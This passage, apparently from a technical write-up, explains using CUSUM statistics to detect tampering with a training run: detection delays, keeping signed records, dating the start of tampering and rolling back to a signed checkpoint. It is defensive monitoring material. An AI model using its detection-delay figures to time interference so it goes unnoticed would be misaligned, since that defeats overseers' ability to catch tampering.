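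Records also help after a late alarm. When the mean time to false alarm is 10,000 readings, the worst shift goes undetected for about 2,300 readings on average, and smaller shifts can last much longer, so an operator should keep signed records at least as far back as the mean time to false alarm. The operator can estimate when the tampering began by finding the last reading at which the CUSUM total was zero. In the worked example, the total was last zero at reading 4 and the tampering started at reading 5. For a training run, the operator can go back to the last signed checkpoint before the estimated start and repeat the training from there.
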